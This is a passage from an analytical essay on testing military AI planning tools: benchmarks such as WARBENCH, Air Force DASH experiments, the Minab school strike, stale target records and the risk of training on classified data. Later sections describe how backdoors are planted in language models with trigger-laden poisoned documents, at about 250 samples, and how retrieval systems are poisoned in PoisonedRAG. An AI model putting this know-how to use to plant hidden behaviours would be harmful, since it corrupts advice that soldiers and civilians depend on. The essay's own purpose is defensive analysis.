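After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A force that asks a chatbot 5,000 questions a day will get about 50 bad answers a day if the failure rate is 1 percent. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

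The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred small variations on one river crossing are closer to one trial than to 300. If the developers replace the underlying model, much of the evidence no longer applies. Suppliers of language models release new ones every few months.

### WARBENCH

Language models are also hard to test on past wars because their training data includes accounts of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real engagements since 1945 and asked for a course of action in each. They removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and dropped scenarios that models could complete from memory. One of their memory checks requires a model's internal probabilities, so they could run it only on openly available models. All three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the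 Arab-Israeli conflict, which suggests that they recognised at least those despite the missing names.

The researchers scored each plan out of ten, with three points for choice of targets, three for allocation of forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops, then divided the total by ten. A plan that ignores the safety of its own soldiers can therefore still score 0.80. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also averaged 0.80 in urban scenarios, and it scored 0.94 in open country.

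The researchers then deleted part of each scenario, or replaced part of it with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible.

| Information given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

Contradictions did more harm than missing information. Li and colleagues found that when reports conflicted, models tended to follow one and ignore the others. When much of the information was missing, models often relied on whatever was left, such as a comparison of troop numbers, instead of asking for more. Both tendencies are dangerous with operational records, which are full of gaps and conflicts. But the benchmark has no scores for human officers working from the same damaged scenarios. If the checklist still gave points for targets described only in the deleted sentences,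 a good officer would have lost points too.

Legal compliance ranged from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that can run on a laptop. Most violations occurred because the model did not identify that a legal limit applied. Having models write out their reasoning first raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, but raised the tactical score by only 0.02.

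The three small models also got much worse when the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The tactical score of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini fell from 0.22 to 0.12, and Llama's legal compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. This is consistent with Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's finding in favour of 4 bits, because they compared large compressed models with smaller uncompressed ones. WARBENCH compressed only models of about 4 billion weights or fewer, which were already failing before compression. It did not test a compressed model of 14 billion weights, the size a military laptop might well run.

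Language models also did the grading, using checklists written by experts in military law. Three of the nine models served as judges, including the two with the highest scores, so those two helped grade their own work. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent without them. That check covered legal verdicts, so it is stronger evidence for the compliance figures than for the tactical scores.

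The tests took place in January and February 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models to replace the ones tested, and two of the three small models date from 2024, so the scores probably understate how well current models would do. The test with contradictory reports is worth repeating on newer models, because such reports cut the score of the best model in the study by almost half.

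### Counting forbidden targets

A tester can also count clear violations without grading the whole plan. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which language models acted for the countries involved and chose what to attack. All three models selected civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times the 0.90 chosen by Gemini 2.5.

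The models also chose more harmful strikes as each crisis went on. Drinkall gave every strike a value for its likely civilian casualties, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A benchmark made up of separate questions, such as WARBENCH, would not detect this rise.

The third model was GPT-4o, and newer models have long since replaced all three. The three were also off-the-shelf products acting without an officer to stop them, so the figures are a poor estimate of what a current military tool would recommend. However, the method is easy to repeat on such a tool and would cost far less than a military exercise.

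### Officers and software in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has tested planning software with the people who might use it, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies get about two weeks to build a tool for one narrow part of directing an air battle. Air battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons during a battle, then work through simulated problems with and without the tool. After the first event, in 2025, the Air Force said crews produced three times as many valid solutions with software as without it, and that machine errors were "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense.

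| Experiment | People alone | With software | Published result on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Errors comparable to human ones; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | None |
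| DASH, July 2026 | Not published | Not published | None |

DASH-2 was about choosing the best weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from an official's figures that the software produced 400 times as many plans per second as humans did. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain in speed at sixteenfold, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Nobody seems to have reconciled the three figures, but the software was much faster by any of them.

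Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a target under cloud. The headline calls such unworkable plans "hallucinations", a word that more often means invented facts, such as an aircraft that does not exist. A battle manager would probably notice an invented aircraft sooner than the wrong sensor for the weather.

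Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to check the solutions to one problem. The tools ranked their solutions, so in practice people would look at the top few. The most useful figure would be the share of top-ranked solutions that work, which the Air Force has not published. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, states that one correction would have raised a tool's validity from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. A new test would have to confirm that forecast.

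The most striking result came from DASH-3, where 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the human ones, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their usual work, involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare as well as aircraft. Participants had about 20 pages to read and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers put them under a lot of stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. None of the tools was ready for operations, and the weapons data was an unclassified approximation because approval for the real networks can take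 months. The winning company had also cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

The 97 percent is also the best score among seven teams, and the best of several scores is partly luck. If all seven tools really produced viable plans 90 percent of the time and each submitted 30 plans (both figures are invented for illustration), there would be about a three-in-four chance that at least one scored 97 percent or more. The Air Force's account doesn't include the other six scores, the number of plans judged, or whether the graders knew which plans came from software.

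Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3. By the rule of three, the rate would be below about 3 percent if the team had checked 100 plans, or about 1 percent if it had checked 300. The result is also weak evidence that developers had fixed the mistake from DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather and people had to announce effects such as a closed airfield.

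Battle managers sat beside the developers throughout these events and taught them the vocabulary of the job. This is a sensible way to build software, but the tools were already tailored to those people and scenarios before the final test. Testing them with a new crew and a different scenario would give a better idea of how they would perform elsewhere.

The more recent events were more ambitious, but their published results include less about quality. In MASH, separate tools identified possible targets, matched weapons to them and wrote plans, so errors could add up from one step to the next, as they do in a retrieval chatbot. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was unfinished but showed a large gain in speed. Henley's official report on the July 2026 event, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes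 software that measured the crews' performance in real time, but the report gives none of the measurements.

### Plans without a right answer

Graders often cannot establish which of two workable plans is better, even when they can check facts such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel for its route. One plan might get a company across a river by dawn with an expected 12 casualties. Another might get it across by noon with an expected five, but leave a neighbouring unit exposed all morning. The choice depends on how much those hours matter, and two competent officers can disagree about that even if they accept all the estimates.

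A plan's quality score partly measures agreement with the people who graded it. Testers should have several officers grade the same plans without knowing who or what wrote them, and publish how often the officers agree with one another. If they agree on 70 percent of plans, a tool that agrees with any given officer 70 percent of the time is doing about as well as another officer would. Testers should count clear errors separately, such as assigning a weapon that cannot see through cloud to a target under cloud, because officers should agree on those.

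Combat can't establish how accurate a tool's advice is either, because a commander can carry out only one plan. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credits an AI tool with saving many aircraft in Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. He was much closer to the events than any outside critic and may be right. But to count the saved aircraft, someone has to estimate how many the force would have lost without the tool.

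One success or failure is poor evidence of a plan's quality, because even a plan with a 90 percent chance of success fails one time in ten. Testers would need about 200 comparable operations planned by each to distinguish reliably between a tool whose plans succeed 90 percent of the time and a staff whose plans succeed 80 percent of the time. That is about 400 operations in total, and no army fights that many comparable river crossings, for example.

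Routine decisions are easier to test properly. A force could run a prediction tool for a month without acting on its output, then compare its warnings with what happened on the roads that convoys used. If a staff considers two supply routes equally good but the software ranks one higher, the commander could choose by tossing a coin and record how the trip went. Over hundreds of trips, this would show whether the higher-ranked routes turned out better, and no one would have to drive a road that the staff thought more dangerous.

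### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the armed services run most tests of their own equipment. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees tests of whether equipment works in realistic combat conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. The office reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so a service that wants to buy something is not the only judge of whether it works.

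In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argues that the office had taken on redundant work that the law did not require and that delayed getting the best systems to troops. It puts the savings at more than $300 million a year. An official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 126 authorised civilian posts. Vacancies may explain the difference.

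The department's case had some support at the time. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Others accepted that equipment might reach troops sooner but feared losing an independent check.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it outside their expertise. GAO warned that equipment could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). If staff have no time to write up a test, soldiers may not learn about a failure it found, such as poor recognition in snow.

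Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross criticised the staff cuts in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by Warren's office (2026). Citing GAO, they wrote that the number of programmes the office oversaw had fallen from 265 to 173, and that staff had lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. GAO attributes the shorter list to several factors, so the cuts may explain only part of it. Warren and Norcross also complained that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. Congress had asked the office to report on the effects of the cuts, and that report was overdue in May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

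The letter does not give the number of AI decision aids among the 173 programmes. The office may well miss new software, because the law does not explicitly require it to oversee a fast-track route that the services use for rapid prototypes. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 efforts on that route, and GAO was concerned that the services might be using the route to avoid operational testing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a different Pentagon office, which is in charge of the responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts that month.

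The public can also see less of the test office's work, because by the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon defends the staff cuts as a way to save money. Saving money is no reason to take down existing reports. The watchdog group POGO keeps copies of the old ones.

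## How records go out of date, get lost or are falsified

Even a carefully tested system gives bad advice if the facts it draws on have changed since the test. Suppose an engineer patrol measured a bridge in 2024 and reported that it could carry 40 tonnes. Two years later, a planning tool routes a column of 35-tonne vehicles across it. To judge that advice, an officer needs the record's provenance, which is the information about where a piece of data came from, when, who has changed it and whether anyone has checked it since. For the bridge, a full provenance record might look like this:

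| Item | Example entry | What it tells the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Engineer patrol, measured on site | Better evidence than a guess from a photograph |
| Date | Measured 3 May 2024, entered 20 May 2024 | The measurement is older than the entry |
| Edits | 22 May 2024: a clerk changed 14 tonnes to 40 | One of the two figures is a typing error, and the patrol can say which |
| Last check | Drone image, 2 February 2026: bridge standing | Nobody has checked the load limit since 2024 |
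| Confidence | High for the width, low for the condition of the piers | Engineers should look at the piers before the column crosses |

A tool that stores only "40 tonnes" leaves out everything that might make the officer hesitate. It also has to record what the last check covered. The drone crew confirmed only that the bridge was still there, so a recent date next to the load limit would mislead the officer into thinking someone had rechecked the limit.

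### How provenance gets lost

Information about where measurements came from is often lost when two headquarters merge their lists of bridges. A program matches the entries by map reference and keeps the most recently dated entry for each bridge. If the date records when somebody imported the file, every old measurement in it appears to have been made on the day of the import.

Summaries can omit when and how a figure was obtained and how uncertain it is. A staff officer or a language model may shorten "a patrol estimated about 40 tonnes in 2024, piers not inspected" to "the bridge carries 40 tonnes". Copies can also miss later corrections. If a planner pastes the figure into a plan and engineers later lower the limit in the database, the plan still has the old number.

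Several copies of one report can also look like independent confirmation. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be intact or destroyed, and a report that it is intact is four times as likely if it really is. Three independent reports then give odds of

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 percent.

If all three reports repeat what one patrol saw, the odds are only 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A program can't distinguish repeated reports from independent ones unless the records show where each report came from.

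### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian officials said it killed at least 175 people. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The victims were civilians, but the same kind of error can send soldiers into a minefield that a database lists as cleared.

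The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard runs. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, and the school gained three public entrances and a sports field. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command, where officers used the data to set the coordinates for the strike.

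The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed a change at a building in 2019. The analyst logged it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

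Each target has a number and an agency that must keep its information current, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A person familiar with the process thought the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The Post's sources differed on what the military thought the building was. One said it was on the list as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot target in the same area. An edit history would show how the building was labelled and how long it had had that label.

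The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* plausibly suggests that the error may have lasted so long because planners had put the whole compound, with an aim point on the future school, into a contingency plan for war with Iran. A former senior defence official similarly told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

The US military's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, which two sources attributed to "expediency". US doctrine also has an optional step, target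 vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that scale, even slow change produces many wrong entries. If 1 percent of listed sites changed their use each year (an invented figure), about 68 of 1,000 entries would be wrong after seven years (1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.068). Re-checking 1,000 fixed sites at half an hour each would take 500 hours, about a week's work for 13 analysts, and a proper check might take several times as long. However, the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to strike, so it seems they could have checked the oldest entries first.

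Most of this account comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). That fits a wrong label much better than a stray missile. The US government rejected the mission's report.

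### Conflicting accounts of the software's part

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further, citing sources who blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They said the base was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance, whereas the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is probably true if someone has set up the software to make such checks.

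*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review said overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

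Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Some staff reportedly thought they already had much the same check. The addition does not prove that the earlier version was defective, since it may be a feature that nobody had ordered before.

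These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the label and failed to correct it, and Maven then seems to have passed it on to staff who trusted the result too much. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* suggests that the software may have made an old error look like a confident analytical finding. Precise coordinates and a priority ranking look like fresh analysis, even if the label behind them is ten years old.

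The military made a similar mistake in 1999, long before it had Maven. The CIA used outdated maps to identify what it thought was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, but the building was the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the resulting air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the CIA's staff were spread too thin. Removing AI would therefore not remove the problem, but AI gives staff another reason to assume that the checking has been done.

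Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike is only loosely comparable to a drone mistaking a tractor for a tank, which is a recognition error that a better model would help prevent. If the published accounts are right, the missiles in Minab hit the building that planners had chosen.

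### When the enemy adapts

A stale entry affects advice about one building or bridge, but distribution shift, a change in conditions after a model is trained, can make the whole model unreliable. Sometimes the inputs change, as when Maven's recognition models were moved from desert to jungle. In other cases the inputs x look the same, but an enemy has adapted and changed P(y | x), the probability of outcome y given x, which is what a predictive model estimates.

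The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers itself to its target by GPS, shows how quickly accuracy records can go out of date. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70 percent of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 percent did six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare.

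A planning tool trained on the early records, with their 70 percent hit rate, would recommend two shells for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, since 1 − 0.30² = 0.91. At the later rate of 6 percent, a battery would need 38 shells, since 1 − 0.94³⁸ = 0.90. The gun, shell and target are the same in both cases, so unless the tool also has data on jamming, its inputs would not show that the hit rate had fallen.

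Adding new records to the old ones corrects the estimate only slowly. If a database holds 1,000 early shots with 700 hits and 100 later shots with 6 hits, the overall hit rate is still 64 percent. Using only the latest 100 shots gives 6 percent, with a plausible range of about 2 to 13 percent. An estimate based on only the latest 20 shots would react sooner, but one hit in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 25 percent. Developers therefore have to decide how much precision to give up for a more current estimate.

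An enemy can also adapt in ways that keep its activity out of the records. In 2024 Russian units began to fly attack drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Jammers don't stop these drones, and radio detectors don't pick them up. If a headquarters counts drones mainly with such detectors, it will record fewer drones as the Russians switch to cable. A model trained on those records would then produce falling estimates of the danger.

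Ukraine's constant supply of new footage is valuable partly because it allows frequent retraining, which helps keep models current. But each new model needs a new test, and if the enemy changes methods every six weeks, the methods will change before a two-month test is finished.

### When advice changes the records

Advice can also distort the records that later advice depends on. Suppose insurgents hide 10 new weapons stores a week in each of two districts. A battalion has one search team, which finds five of that week's stores in whichever district it visits. The software recommends the district with more recorded finds. District A starts with 11 and district B with 10, so the team goes to A each week. After ten weeks, A has 61 recorded finds and B still has 10.

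The map now makes A look six times as bad as B, although the two are identical. The usual accuracy checks may not reveal this feedback loop. The team found weapons all ten times the software sent it somewhere, so the software appears to have been right every time.

In their 2016 article *To Predict and Serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published crime-prediction algorithm to police records of drug arrests in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have repeatedly sent officers to neighbourhoods where police had already made many arrests, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

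The battalion can reduce the problem by recording its searches as well as its finds, so that district B appears as unsearched rather than safe. It could also choose which district to search at random one week in five. Some of those searches will find less than the software's choice would have, so a commander who is short of troops may not want to make them.

Target records can also form a feedback loop. After a strike, US analysts normally assess the damage in up to three stages. In the first two, they answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. The Minab strike could count as a success by that standard, and a model trained only on those answers could learn that the target record was correct. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission, so they are more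 likely to find a wrong label.

Cohen reports that the Pentagon had not ordered this third stage for Minab by early July, though sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace it. That may be a good reason, but commanders were still launching strikes from the same target data, and other out-of-date entries could lead to more mistaken strikes before the investigation ended. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

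### Records falsified on purpose

Records can also be false because someone meant to deceive. An informant may invent an arms cache to earn a reward or to get a rival arrested, and a duty officer who believes the story will log it like any other report. An enemy can send false radio messages for the other side to intercept, or drive the same trucks past a drone several times to look like a larger force.

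Decoys can produce false records that seem especially convincing because they include pictures. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles. A Russian analyst who believed those strikes had succeeded would have logged destroyed launchers. If developers later trained a recognition model on the footage, the model would learn to identify wooden decoys as real launchers.

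Data poisoning is a form of falsification in which an attacker adds material to a model's training data to teach it a hidden behaviour. Often the behaviour appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase, called a trigger. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

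In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

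Attacks with 100 poisoned documents did not work reliably, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was still vulnerable, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of its training text.

The experiment has limits. It tested whether a model would produce gibberish, which is simple and easy to notice, whereas an attacker would rather have a model that gives subtly bad advice about one type of minefield. The researchers did not establish whether the pattern holds for much larger models, or whether the behaviour would survive all the later training that companies give their products. An outsider would also find it much harder to place documents in a closed military collection than on a public website. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a collection is safe just because it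 is large.

Attackers can poison a retrieval system by adding false texts to the documents it searches, without changing the language model's training. In *PoisonedRAG*, published in 2024, Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of millions and got the model to give the answer they wanted about 90 percent of the time. The false texts had to resemble the question closely enough for the search program to pick them. An army forum that any soldier can post on would be easier to attack this way, for example through a stolen account, than a library of approved manuals.

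### Signatures, expiry dates and cross-checks

A digital signature makes later tampering with a record detectable. A program calculates the signature from the record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Checking the signature would reveal an intruder's change to a bridge's load limit. But the signature doesn't show whether the record was true when it was signed, so the check would miss an honest mistake or an informant's lie. For example, the DIA could have validly signed the wrong entry for Minab.

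Expiry dates deal with age. If a share h of records of a certain kind becomes wrong in each period, the time t after which only a share p is still right is

t = ln(p) / ln(1 − h)

If 2 percent of bridge records become wrong each year and staff want at least 95 percent to be right, the records should expire after about two and a half years. If 10 percent of jammer settings become wrong each week, the same standard gives a limit of about three and a half days. The hard part is estimating how fast records become wrong, which requires staff to re-check a random sample of old records and count the errors.

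An expiry date works only if people act on it. The entry for Minab was years old, and the platform reportedly warned its users. If a force lets thousands of records expire at the start of a war, it will have more warnings than its analysts can check, and commanders will be tempted to override them all at once. The software could instead block an expired target until someone has checked it.

Blocking other expired records would be dangerous, though. Mines may well still be there after a minefield report expires, so the software should keep showing the report and mark it as old. An expired report that a road is clear should no longer count as evidence that the road is safe.

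Cross-checks compare a record with a second source. The Decoder reports that targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and that the check flags 80 percent of the wrong entries and 5 percent of the right ones. Analysts would then examine about 58 entries instead of 1,000. They would find eight of the errors, and the other two would pass the check. Palantir does not appear to have published such figures for Maven's new function.

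An enemy who knows about the check can exploit it, for instance by listing a barracks as a clinic on a public map. Linking more databases can also spread false information. If the analyst's 2019 tool had fed into the target database, the correction would probably have reached Central Command, but so would any false entry in that tool.

Looking for poisoned documents by hand is less promising. If an attacker has hidden 250 among 10 million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 22 percent chance of including any. Reviewers do better if they know where each document came from, because they can start with sources that are new or that anyone can edit.

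The US military already has a second source to check its targets against: its no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that helped to update them, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that Hegseth's staff cuts had stopped the updates. According to Erfan, Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. An automatic comparison of the target list with the no-strike list might therefore have checked one outdated record against another.

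## What secrecy does to training, access and checking

The records that could correct a wrong target entry or an old bridge report are often secret, so the soldier who needs them may not be allowed to see them. Martin explains in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) that the United States marks sensitive information at three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The level depends on how much harm a leak could do. A leak of Secret information could cause serious damage to national security, and a leak of Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage.

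A clearance lets people see material up to a certain level, but only if they also need it for their work. Agencies divide their most sensitive material further into compartments, each with its own list of readers. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond says that an analyst working on Iraq has no reason to read secret agents' reports on Chinese military technology. These restrictions limit how much one spy can steal.

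### Reading a secret and learning it

Retrieval lets a language model use a secret document without changing the model's weights. According to German, secure versions of retrieval systems often delete the questions and answers when a session ends. If the model is fine-tuned on the document instead, its weights learn from the document, and every user shares those weights.

Suppose an intelligence report names a petrol-station owner who warns US patrols about bombs. A retrieval system can restrict the report to the few officers who deal with him. If developers fine-tune a model on the report, a corporal who asks the model which villagers are friendly might get the man's name. The model may instead have retained nothing about him, but nobody can reliably tell by looking at the weights.

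Brandon Stackpole, who manages a classified-communications programme for the US Army, favours training a model on classified libraries inside a network with no outside connection in AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*. Experienced analysts would then correct and rank its answers. To prevent invented answers, the model would have to find documents and cite them instead of answering from memory.

The closed network would keep most outsiders away, but everyone inside it would still share the same weights. The citation rule also weakens the case for training on secrets, because a model that has to look up every fact mainly needs to learn vocabulary and format, and it could probably learn those from less sensitive documents.

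### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 a US defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would happen in accredited data centres that hold a copy of the model and the data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases, with a clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well the models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

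The trial is a sensible precaution because it could show whether the extra training improves a model enough to justify the risk. Developers could also use it to measure leaks by planting invented secrets in the training data and trying to get the model to repeat them. Satellite images would be a poor choice for this test because the main worry is about text.

Since March, the Pentagon has announced much about using models on secret networks but almost nothing about training them there. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that the companies will deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". Level 6 networks handle Secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most classified systems, according to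 Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts on the day of the announcement, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). These announcements concern the use of models. By early December there appeared to be no public confirmation that any company had begun training a language model on classified data under the March plan.

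The Pentagon has released only parts of the contracts that might settle the question. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. The agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025 all provide for a two-way exchange of data with the Pentagon, which could cover anything from test results to training records.

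### How much training text comes back out

The danger of training on secrets depends on how often models repeat what they have learned. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports getting four commercial models to reproduce thousands of words of the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word. The longest passage from Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words, and the longest from GPT-4.1 was 821.

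Those models are now old, and a famous book is an extreme case because the web contains so many copies of it. Repetition is one of the strongest influences on what a model memorises, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). A model is therefore much less likely to memorise a single patrol report than Harry Potter. But units often paste text from yesterday's report into today's, and the operating frequency of one enemy radar may appear in hundreds of documents.

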